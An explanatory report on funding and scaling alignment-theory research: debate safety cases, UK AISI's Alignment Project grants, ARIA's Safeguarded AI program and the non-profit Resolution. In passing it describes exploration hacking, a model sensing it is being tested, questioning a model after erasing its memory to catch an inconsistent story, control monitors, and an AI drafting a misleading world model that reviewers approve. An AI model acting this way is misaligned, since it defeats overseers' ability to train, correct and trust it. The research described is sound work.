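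An agenda can therefore absorb people without advancing its theory. A tenth question set would give ten more people a publishable project without making progress on the stability condition. These experiments do help show whether the theory is useful for real systems, which is also progress. A company could check the condition about critics and judges before relying on debate. But a method can work for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and then the theorem gives no assurance that it will keep working with more capable models.

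### The proponents' answer

Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, would accept that no accuracy figure proves the theory. They argue that proofs are only one part of the case for a trained system's safety and the other parts need experiments. Their safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company.

It depends on four claims. Training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy. At that equilibrium, the agent must give mostly correct answers. The agent must keep doing so once deployed, which Buhl and colleagues would ensure by continuing to train it. Finally, the setting must be one where a few wrong answers can't do serious harm.

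Human-subject studies address the second claim. A proof can show that the protocol gives nearly the same answer as an impossibly long process in which people check every branch of every argument, but not that those people would be right. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, because the debaters will learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues found one such systematic mistake, but their judges read whole debates. In the safety case, people (or a model imitating them) judge only the small claims at the ends of the branches. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on claims of that size to find out how much of the 8.6-point shift remains.

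Exploration studies fall under the first claim. A model might avoid a winning strategy, such as revealing a good counterargument, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and train only Bob for longer. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. They also suggest tools based on ARC's heuristic explanations and on singular learning theory. They say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and call this a major gap.

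This answer makes a convincing case for experiments, but not for every experiment that is easy to run. Exploration studies require training capable models, so compute and access will limit how many people can work on them. Human-subject studies have room for far more people, provided they measure what the argument needs. Past experience suggests they can. Theorists knew that honest play might need too much computation, but it took experiments with human debaters to show that dishonest debaters could exploit this in ordinary arguments about physics. The experimenters learned this by studying how the dishonest side won, which the percentage of correct verdicts would not have shown.

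The black-box result of Li and colleagues suggests another set of experiments. If protocols can't improve much without assumptions about human judgment, theorists need to know which assumptions are true. For example, people's mistakes on related sub-claims might be independent, or they might lean in a predictable direction. A psychologist could test for either pattern without reading the proofs, but someone who knows the proofs has to say which one would be useful.

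Six people wrote the corrected paper on prover-estimator debate. If each could advise two outside teams of four (an optimistic guess, since none of them does this full time), about 48 experimenters could work on questions that matter to the theory. Many more could run accuracy comparisons without this advice.

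## The UK Alignment Project: a government grant program

If six debate theorists could each advise two outside teams, someone would still have to find and pay those teams. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tried to do both, for debate and for alignment research in general. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and invited people who had never worked on alignment to apply.

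Its alignment team had already explained why it expected outsiders to be useful. In its research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, it argued that researchers have trouble telling which problems to solve next, so they pick ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others. It also argued that people with different expertise could work on many of the subproblems in parallel, once someone had mapped how those subproblems depend on each other. The team proposed to map these dependencies with sketches of safety cases, like the one Buhl and colleagues wrote for debate.

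### Problems written for outsiders

ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* summarizes UK AISI's list of questions by discipline. The list starts with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. Cognitive science, interpretability and benchmark design come later, toward the empirical end. UK AISI advised readers to go straight to their own field.

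AISI's *Learning Theory*, the statement for learning theorists, is an example of the translation. It describes an alignment failure as a learning failure, in which a model does well on the loss it was trained on but acts unsafely in a different setting, such as when the inputs have changed or an attacker has chosen the worst possible prompt. Learning theorists have studied both situations for years under other names, so they can start from theorems they already know.

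A written problem can replace some of the tacit understanding that researchers would need to choose one themselves. Someone at AISI chooses the problem once, and hundreds of people can then work on it, though an expert still has to interpret the results.

Writing good statements also takes people who know both fields, and AISI had more of them for some subjects than for others. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of the questions are about debate and other kinds of scalable oversight. AISI said the uneven detail reflected where its staff and collaborators had worked, not that the other areas were less important. Yet the stated aim of *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* was to focus on areas that the AI safety community underrates, so newcomers to the least explored areas probably got the least guidance.

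### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Any university, non-profit or company in the world could apply, subject to background checks. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites people "just beginning to explore" the subject. Grants would usually be between £50,000 and £1 million, with cloud-computing credits for projects that needed them.

Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. They also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work.

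AISI judged these on five criteria. A project had to be relevant to preventing harm from misaligned AI, feasible in the time and budget proposed, and innovative. It also had to be actionable, with tangible outputs and a plausible route to use, and its team had to have the skills to deliver it.

| Stage | Planned timing in 2025 | Who judged | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Deadline September 10, results September 17 | AISI | Over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
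| Full applications | Four weeks of work with a sponsor, to October 15 | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | 101 |
| Grants | Decisions November 5 to 19 | The funders, using those reviews | 60 |

The figures come from AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and the dates from its *How to apply*. If every applicant used the full word allowance, AISI had about 960,000 words to read in the week its timetable allowed. AISI didn't announce the grants until February 2026, so some part of the process took longer than planned.

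Each shortlisted applicant worked with a Research Sponsor, an AISI researcher who spent a month helping to improve the proposal's budget, work plan and theory of change (the explanation of how the research would make AI safer). The theory of change is the hardest of these for someone new to alignment to write alone. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel, so none of them voted on a proposal they had helped improve. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria.

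About one in eight applicants made the shortlist, and 59% of those got a grant. The winners were in only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money did not influence the selection and paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 projects. The reviewers evidently found nearly twice that many worth funding, so money limited this round more than the supply of good proposals did. But their judgment was a forecast, and it can't show whether the sixtieth project will add anything.

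The criteria also favored some kinds of useful work over others. To count as innovative, a proposal had to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. A proposal to repeat Liu and colleagues' debate experiment on smaller claims, or to label ordinary text so that others could test Simplex's theory, might have scored badly, although both agendas need such work. Theorists may have had trouble with the demand for tangible outputs, since nobody can promise a proof by a given month. AISI paid most grants monthly in arrears, if the recipient had reported on agreed milestones.

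### What three of the awards pay for

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism and information design, which study how rules and access to information change what people do. They are using their grant to apply both to AI systems. One part of the project models how a system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow.

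The other part, which they call memory design, has no real equivalent among humans. The designer of an AI system can decide what it remembers. For example, an inspector could question a model, erase its memory of the conversation and ask again in a different way. The model couldn't keep its story consistent by remembering its first answer. Economists have a lot of theory about what people reveal under different rules, and they would need to work out which results still hold when one party can be made to forget. They can do much of this without knowing how a transformer works, though someone else may have to tell them whether their model of an AI system leaves out anything important.

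Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimizers, which are training algorithms such as gradient descent. Engineers can't predict which of many possible solutions today's optimizers will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, so that its behavior follows a known probability distribution.

Silverstein and Ganguli would address a gap in singular learning theory by changing the optimizer so that a formula applies by design, whereas Murfet and his colleagues try to find out how far Watanabe's formula applies to existing optimizers.

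They plan to test the method at a meaningful scale and to see whether changing the attention blocks of transformers speeds up training. Then they will try to steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The method is useful for alignment only if this steering works. It would also have to compete with ordinary optimizers, because companies are unlikely to give up much performance for predictability.

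The third award went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build what it calls Scientist AI. One component would keep track of where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, so that the model learns to separate facts from opinions. A second component would propose hypotheses and a third would check them. These two would communicate in ordinary language to keep the reasoning readable, and LawZero would train the checker to have as little agency as possible.

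LawZero was already working on AI safety, so this grant supports an existing agenda, while the other two bring in new people. Bengio is also one of the program's seven expert advisers. According to AISI, the advisers guide the program's direction and research focus, which doesn't necessarily include choosing the grants.

AISI published these descriptions when it announced the awards, so they describe plans, not results. It is still early for results, because AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects, and one starting in spring 2026 could run until 2028. AISI's support for Balcells and colleagues' paper may have come from one of its other grant programs.

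### How many people, and how much help

A grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, for example, will support five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). If I assume a round figure of £90,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, the total would be £900,000, close to the top of the program's usual range.

At the same rate, £27 million would pay for 300 years of work, or 150 people for two years. Many of them would do empirical work that isn't based on a theory. But this one round of grants could support more than half as many people as work on all seven theory-led agendas in Arb Research's survey combined, even by the survey's highest estimates.

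AISI's alignment team was much smaller. Arb Research estimated that 5 to 10 FTEs worked on the team's asymptotic guarantees agenda. If that was roughly the size of the whole team, each member would have had 10 to 20 shortlisted applicants to sponsor. At three hours a week per applicant, for a meeting and comments on a draft, each sponsor would have needed 30 to 60 hours a week for four weeks. Either the sponsors gave less help than that, or some of them were among AISI's more than 100 technical staff but outside the alignment team.

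The grants need less attention per week but for much longer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers each project an expert researcher "to bounce ideas off throughout". If each of 60 projects took an hour a week, each member of a team of ten would spend six hours a week on them, or twelve in a team of five.

This is far less than it would take to supervise 150 new employees. Bergemann is already the equivalent of a lead researcher in his own field, so he doesn't need anyone at AISI to teach him how to run a research project or to supervise his students. He lacks knowledge of alignment. A few alignment experts can therefore support more people through a grant program than they could in an organization that hires junior staff.

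The arrangement works best when a question needs little background. No one could have learned ARC's plans, as they stood when Matolcsi worked there, from an hour a week with an adviser. The schedule also made it harder to learn on the job. AISI wanted projects to start within two weeks of the funding agreement. Someone at its August 2025 webinar pointed out that this left no time to recruit researchers, so any delay would take time from the project.

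### The second round that didn't open

When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. The UK government repeated this in its press release, and in March AISI's website still gave the same timing.

In May, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and first author on the 2018 debate paper, announced that he was leaving. He gave family reasons, and later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that living in the United States was better for his partner. He was moving to the San Francisco Bay Area to start a non-profit, now called Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team became co-founders, and more of the team's researchers joined them.

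By August, AISI had changed the program's page to say that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programs.

AISI gave no reason on that page. The departures are an obvious possible reason, though the timing doesn't prove it. A second round of the same size would have needed sponsors for another hundred or so applicants while the first 60 projects were running. The funders may also have wanted to see results before paying for more, or AISI's priorities may have changed. AISI would also have needed to raise or set aside more money, because the first round had spent money from more than a dozen backers.

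Mathematicians who missed the first deadline and spent the spring preparing for the next one had nothing to apply to. Professors take on doctoral students for at least three years, so they need to believe that funding will last that long before they change research direction.

### What Irving thought of research in government

After leaving Google DeepMind, Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and under-resourced. He expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice when he joined, because he thought most of that research belonged inside AI companies.

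He later called this "a bad take". In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote that companies have the advantage in work that needs full access to frontier models or very large training runs. People at these companies easily come to think that this is the only important work. The companies' safety research covers a narrow range of strategies, and independent groups can try the others.

The advantages he found in government were mostly about influence. In his first days he checked the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, so AISI could present outside research groups' findings alongside its own and get a better hearing than the groups would alone. Being close to national-security staff also helped with risks that depend on secret information.

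None of this is much help to someone trying to prove a theorem about debate. Irving made a related distinction, writing that some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some because it is an independent research organization full of talented people. Alignment theory seems to belong mainly to the second kind, and researchers can do such work just as well at a non-profit if someone funds it.

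By his account, he at first spent about 80% of his time on one technical subject, safety cases, and 20% on general advice. By the end he spent 20% on alignment and 80% advising teams across AISI, with a focus on catastrophic risks. He enjoyed the variety, and the advice may well have been worth more than the research he would have done. But he was one of the few people who could lead work on the theory of debate, and as AISI became more successful, other demands seem to have taken more of his time away from it.

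He found AISI slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, partly because it was small. It became a bit more bureaucratic as it grew, but he thought that good results had earned it more freedom. He said AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, and that the juniors could sometimes use more experienced advice. This is his most important complaint for an agenda whose growth depends on lead researchers.

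Irving had reasons to be kind, since he was staying on as an adviser and used the same post to invite experienced researchers to apply for his old job. His praise therefore deserves somewhat less weight, and his remark about senior staff more, although that remark also served as a recruiting pitch.

### What is left at AISI

In October 2026 AISI still listed alignment among its areas of technical research, next to safeguards and control (limiting the damage a misaligned system can do). Control is easier to fit into a government institute. Irving described how AISI's researchers at first had to invent defenses to attack, because no company had any in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind, so researchers can now test real defenses. There is less agreement about what to test in alignment, or even about what the threat looks like.

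When the podcast's host asked Irving what AISI should do before superintelligence arrives, he talked about testing models for dangerous capabilities, strengthening companies' defenses and advising on policy, but didn't mention alignment theory.

Theorists seeking grants have fewer options than a year ago. AISI now sends them to its *Grants* page, which in May described two other programs. One, for research on how society can withstand AI-related risks, had closed after choosing 20 projects. The other, the Challenge Fund, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and concentrates on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse, though it accepts proposals on other safety topics. Its largest grant is less than half the average Alignment Project grant.

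The 60 projects will probably continue, because their funding doesn't depend on a second round. In August, after Irving's announcement, the program was still offering each project an expert on its page. If the alignment team has shrunk from ten people to five and nobody else at AISI is helping, keeping that promise would take each remaining team member about a day and a half a week.

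## Safeguarded AI: a government program built around one theory

The Alignment Project pays 60 groups to work on questions from many fields. In Safeguarded AI, a program started by another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), every group was to build part of the same system. ARIA committed £59 million to it, more than twice the Alignment Project's budget. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the program. It began in mid-2024, a year before the Alignment Project opened, and is due to end in late 2027.

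The program's theory belongs to guaranteed-safe AI, the largest of the agendas in Arb Research's table. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) starts from the gaps that ordinary testing leaves and seeks a guarantee that the chance of harm stays below a chosen limit in every situation the system could plausibly encounter.

### World model, specification and proof

Such a guarantee requires a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world where the AI will act, such as a power grid. It also requires a safety specification, a formal statement of what must not happen. In Dalrymple's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A proof certificate must then show that the AI meets the specification within the world model. A checker, simple enough for people to verify by hand, accepts or rejects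 the certificate.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a reactor (the numbers are invented). In the world model, the temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by one degree. The reactor fails if it ever gets 20 degrees hotter than it is now. No simulation can run long enough to rule that out, but a formula can put an upper limit on the probability of failure. Each temperature gets a score of 2^(x−20), where x is the number of degrees above the present temperature. The score at failure is therefore 1. A rise doubles the score and a fall halves it, so the score stays the same on average, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. By a standard theorem, the probability of ever reaching 1 is at most the present score, 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

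Finding the right score may take a long search, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. Dalrymple could therefore plan to have powerful but untrusted AI systems find the proofs, because a false proof would fail the check.

A checker can also work while the system is running. Before each action, it must confirm that a simpler backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The check on the previous action has already shown that the backup will work.

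Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. In a later revision of the thesis, he also allowed weaker guarantees, from methods whose estimates are certain to become correct only with unlimited computation, because he wasn't sure strict proofs would be feasible.

### Who was to build what

ARIA divided the work into parts and advertised most of them separately. The budgets below come from ARIA's calls for proposals, ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, and a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The number of application teams comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

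| Part | Task | Advertised budget | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Define one mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates | Up to £3.5 million for the first year | 22 projects |
| Software and interfaces | Build the database, the checker, and tools for writing and reviewing models | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 teams planned |
| Social questions | Work out how people should agree on acceptable risks | £3.4 million | 6 teams |
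| Machine learning | Train AI to write models, reason about them, verify plans and control systems | £18 million, after £1 million for planning | One new non-profit planned |
| Applications | Try the method in areas such as energy and health care | Part of the remaining £19 million or so | 9 teams in the first phase |

ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards, so it evidently found more good proposals than it had planned for. Most of the leaders work at universities, on subjects such as probability, the verification of ordinary software, and category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. Two came from agendas described earlier. Vanessa Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, and Fernando Rosas uses computational mechanics, as Simplex does.

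According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theorists were meant to produce a single document, a dissertation-length definition of the languages. In August 2026, 15 of the projects were active and seven, including Kosoy's, had closed.

The other parts depended on that document. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the machine-learning organization, gives most of these dates. The start date of the software work comes from ARIA's call for software teams.

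| Planned date | What was to happen |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software teams start and draw up requirements with the theorists |
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organization approves the requirements |
| July 2026 | ARIA chooses two to four applications to develop fully |
| September 2026 | The theorists hand over the full definition of the language |
| August to September 2027 | The software is finished, and the machine-learning organization takes over its maintenance |
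| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots |

The software teams would therefore work for 15 months before they had a full definition of the language they were implementing. ARIA told applicants not to send a technical design for "a set of requirements that doesn't exist yet". After a year, it would decide whether each team had understood the requirements well enough to continue. The application teams also had to start early, by writing models and specifications by hand, and would have only three or four months with the finished software. They would lose all of that time if the theorists were four months late and the engineers couldn't catch up.

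Dalrymple had anticipated the difficulty. In 2024 he listed as an open question how each part could start sooner, perhaps by using a preliminary version of whatever it depended on. He planned quarterly workshops where teams would agree on exchange formats. He also moved the applications call forward so that users' needs could influence the theory before it was finished.

### The £18 million award that ARIA canceled

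The machine-learning work was supposed to happen inside one secure British non-profit. Dalrymple wanted secrecy because the same methods could help people misuse AI. ARIA ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts, since it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants had up to 10 pages to describe the science and up to 40 to explain how they would run the organization. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had named Yoshua Bengio the program's scientific director.

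The deadline was October 1, 2025. In late November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explained why ARIA had stopped the selection. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the capabilities the organization was meant to develop. He had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

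*Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) gives a similar explanation from a company that the program funds. The planners no longer think they need to fine-tune frontier models before anyone can use the mathematical tools.

This is a good reason to cancel, but it may not be the only one. In 2024 Dalrymple asked whether the program would attract strong enough people to Britain for this work. Within a few months, the winner would have needed excellent machine-learning researchers, top-level security, a new legal structure and outside money. ARIA hasn't said how good the applications were, so outsiders can't tell how far a shortage of suitable teams contributed. The organization was also supposed to produce a verifiable controller, which better general models don't automatically supply.

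### From power grids to cybersecurity

In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications. It let the first-phase projects finish but dropped the planned second phase, in which a few teams would have built full products for physical infrastructure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress had disproved this. Defending critical systems against AI-assisted attackers had become more urgent. Dalrymple had also argued that results come faster in information technology.

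Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She wrote that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient.

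ARIA then chose eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. The projects will try to use AI to produce proofs for real software and hardware, ranging from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still calling for more teams, which will work in eight-week cycles, and a central team will attack each verified system.

HACMS, a research program of the US defense agency DARPA, is a precedent for this. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Proofs for larger systems used to take far too much labor, and ARIA is betting that AI can do that work.

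The new commitments are hard to reconcile with the program's official budget. The advertised budgets for theory, software and social questions, plus the £18 million and the £22 million, come to £61.1 million, not counting the first application projects. ARIA must have spent less than it advertised in some area, found more money, or counted some money twice.

### What the program has delivered

Most of the published output so far is mathematics. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the funded theory projects. The paper covers Lyapunov functions, which are certificates that a system will settle down, and how to combine certificates for separate parts into one for the whole system. This matters for the program because nobody could write a proof about an entire power grid in one piece.

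The list also includes CatColab, the Topos Institute's software for building formal models collaboratively. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database, records it as one of ARIA's software grants, though the recorded date is five months before ARIA's call for software teams.

The application team that ARIA features most prominently studies the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in that industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners, but ARIA reports no system in operation. In August 2026, one month before the original deadline, ARIA still described the theorists' joint document as an intended output.

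In 2024, Dalrymple promised to demonstrate an AI system that came with a quantitative guarantee and beat existing methods in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. None of this work is that demonstration. The cybersecurity projects may produce something impressive before the end of 2027, but they will mostly prove that software is correct, which is easier to specify than safe behavior in the world.

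### Can anyone write the world model?

The main technical objection is that world models and specifications may be impossible to obtain for the settings where AI is most dangerous. In the reactor example, the calculated risk depends on the model's assumption that the chance of a rise is 1/3. If the true chance is 0.4, the same method gives a risk of about 1 in 3,300, which is above Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000. If it is 1/2, the reactor is certain to fail eventually. The checker would still accept the original proof in both cases, because it checks the proof against the model and has no access to the reactor.

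Engineers can model a reactor from measurements, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice, or of what an AI that does scientific research might discover. Someone would also have to define "harm" formally in each setting, and a proof based on a bad definition would not show that the system is safe.

Dalrymple made answering this objection the stated purpose of the program's theory and software. AI systems would draft the models from data and scientific papers, and experts would review every change. The models could also represent gaps in knowledge. For example, if engineers know only that the chance of a rise is never above 0.35, the reactor's risk is at most about 1 in 238,000, even if that chance varies from minute to minute. Software would also compare new measurements with the model and raise an alarm if they disagreed.

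These are good answers for systems that people already understand fairly well. But Dalrymple's own criteria for early applications required a solid scientific understanding, adequate measurements and behavior predictable in principle, and an AI that can act freely on the internet meets none of these criteria.

His plan didn't require a guarantee for such an AI right away. If countries used superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, those systems might strengthen society enough to make freer use safe later. He argued that cooperation could be rational if this period of restricted use lasted less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Ammann's judgment about international consensus greatly weakens this argument, since countries and companies are unlikely to wait for guarantees without an agreement.

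She also concedes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. An AI can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could draft a misleading world model that reviewers approve. The program therefore needs some alignment progress from elsewhere.

### Dividing an unfinished theory

The schedule shows the problems with handing out parts of a theory before anyone has settled it. The canceled organization was supposed to approve the software requirements and later maintain the code, so its loss left gaps in work that ARIA had not canceled. Ammann now lists long-term maintenance among her open questions. The theorists' work is also hard to combine because their projects describe changing systems in different ways, and somebody has to fit these descriptions into one language. Funding 22 projects instead of 16 probably made that task harder, although it also gave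 ARIA more ideas to choose from.

But the division made it cheap to change course. ARIA had budgeted £1 million for up to five teams to plan the machine-learning organization, and it could stop before committing the other £18 million. The tool builders kept their contracts and objectives. A good proof checker is useful for firewalls as well as power grids. ARIA also requires open licenses for the software, so others can use it even if the gatekeeper never works. Ammann's succession is also encouraging because it suggests that someone other than the founder could learn the program well enough to lead it.

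£59 million would pay for about 190 people for three and a half years at £90,000 per researcher per year, the rate used for the Alignment Project. That headcount is nearly twice Arb Research's highest estimate for the whole of guaranteed-safe AI in 2025. A program can take on so many people partly because a machine can check their proofs, so newcomers don't need Dalrymple to do it. Experts still have to decide whether the model and the specification are right.

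At the same rate, the £22 million for cybersecurity would pay for about 240 years of one researcher's work. Researchers funded this way may make important software much harder to attack, including by AI. But they will learn little about whether anyone can write a trustworthy world model for an open-ended setting, and without such a model the theory can't protect people from a general-purpose AI.

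## Resolution: a plan for 40 to 80 staff and automated research

Resolution is bringing several unfinished theories into one organization, unlike ARIA, which divided one among dozens of groups. Researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team launched it in June 2026 as a non-profit based mainly in Berkeley and want it to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. Two of the founders, Irving and Murfet, probably know the theory of debate and singular learning theory as well as anyone does. If they think they can use that many colleagues, that is some of the best evidence that these agendas can grow, though founders also have to raise money, which could bias their estimate.

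Clark (2026) described the plan in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of under-resourced bets. The organization was then called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced that it had been renamed Resolution because a friend of his had just started a company with the original name.

Resolution's founders want principled reasons to expect that the good behavior companies see in training and tests will continue where nobody can easily test it. They call this higher confidence, and they want it before anyone trains a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. One such reason would be a better scientific account of how networks learn. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that holds given enough data and training time, which AISI's alignment team was already seeking. The founders don't expect to prove such a theorem about real neural networks.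 They hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

### What the grant pays for

At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then granted it $160 million, about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI (converted at $1.35 to the pound). Resolution reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. The Alignment Project took about five months from its first deadline to announce its awards.

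The base grant is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving apparently doesn't assume that Resolution can find enough good people.

Salaries are unlikely to use up the base soon. If each employee costs $400,000 a year with overheads, and the staff grows steadily from 30 to 80 over two years, the average staff of 55 will cost $22 million a year, or $44 million in total. That leaves $64 million of the base for compute, grants to others and later years. The founders expect most of their impact to come from AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves), which use a lot of compute. The founders want to raise at least ten times as much if they can show that many lines of research work in parallel this way.

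### Why one large organization

Several non-profits work on alignment theory, but Resolution argues that none has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale. Doing so within two or three years would take more engineering than a small group can manage.

But small size may not be why they haven't succeeded. The theories may not be good enough yet, or companies may see no need for them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that decades of success have taught companies to rely on experiments, and that even those who now say they want theory aren't doing it. A large organization can fix a shortage of engineers, but that alone won't make a theory correct or persuade a company to use it.

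The theories may also be more useful in combination. Singular learning theory might show when during training a small intervention would have a large effect, but it doesn't specify which behavior to aim for. Debate is a way to judge behavior, but it works only if training reaches the equilibrium where honesty wins. Learning theorists may be able to say which equilibria training can reach. Research on heuristic explanations has produced conjectures that complexity theorists might be able to settle.

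The founders think such exchanges happen too slowly between organizations. If superintelligence is two and a half years away, groups that compare notes every six months will do so only five times, while people in one building can do it every week. This is plausible, but the founders' main evidence is their own experience working together while at AISI and Timaeus, and they don't name a result from it.

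Security is the most straightforward reason for a large organization. Companies now sometimes hold back their best models for a while, and may refuse to share them with outsiders whose security is weak. Most small theory groups can't afford good security, but many teams in one organization can share its cost, and can also share the software for running agents.

No single theory has to absorb 80 people. In an interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours on June 29, Irving listed six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the characters a model can take on), agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed minds) and philosophy. An equal split of 40 to 80 staff would give each area about 7 to 13 people, and fewer researchers after subtracting engineers and operations staff. That is close to the size of the smaller agendas in Arb Research's table.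 Irving also said that areas can differ in size and that a few people can be enough for one.

Simple arithmetic supports spreading people across more areas. Suppose each of the six areas independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A seventh area would raise it to 30%. To get the same increase by enlarging one of the six, you would have to nearly double that area's chance, from 5% to 9.75%. The 5% is invented, and the areas aren't fully independent because they could share a mistaken assumption. But if an area's returns fall as it grows, adding areas is a better use of new people, provided someone can lead them.

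### Directors before staff

Resolution's growth therefore depends on finding a handful of research directors. Each will have substantial freedom over an area's direction, culture and hiring, and will report to Irving. The founders want to keep the focus, strong leadership and low coordination overhead of small teams. They also say the final list of areas will depend on which directors join.

Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. This protects the directors' time, but it also means Resolution will hire from the existing supply of experienced researchers and do little to enlarge it.

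Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to spend money on founding new groups, and that its own recruiting may make this worse. Losing one lead could halve the number of people a small group has room for. With the earlier invented numbers, where each lead can guide four others, a group with two leads has room for ten people, but only five if one lead leaves for Resolution. The lead may do better research at Resolution, but won't train four juniors there unless Resolution hires them. AISI's alignment team has already lost several researchers to Resolution.

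As remedies, the founders propose to publish openly by default, share automation tools where security allows, and urge funders to support smaller organizations. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, one of them will also advise people starting safety research organizations on strategy and hiring, usually for one or two hours a week. These measures would help a group with money or management problems more than one that has just lost its best theorist.

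Compute is easier to buy, but Resolution has ruled out large training runs. It will pay for heavy use of language models and for small and medium-sized experiments. It will need companies' cooperation to find out what happens at frontier scale. Irving hopes to show a company that one training algorithm fails where another works, either in theory or in a small experiment, and then have the company try to replicate the result on its own systems.

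### The first 30 people

Resolution was "approaching 30 staff" within a couple of months of its launch, according to a recruiting notice in *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That appears to be the latest public figure as of early October 2026.

Much of the increase came from people who were already doing this work. Resolution merged with Timaeus, which had planned for about twelve staff, and AISI's alignment team probably had five to ten. Those two groups could account for as many as 22 of the 30, although some of AISI's team stayed at AISI. The field as a whole has therefore gained far fewer alignment theorists than Resolution has.

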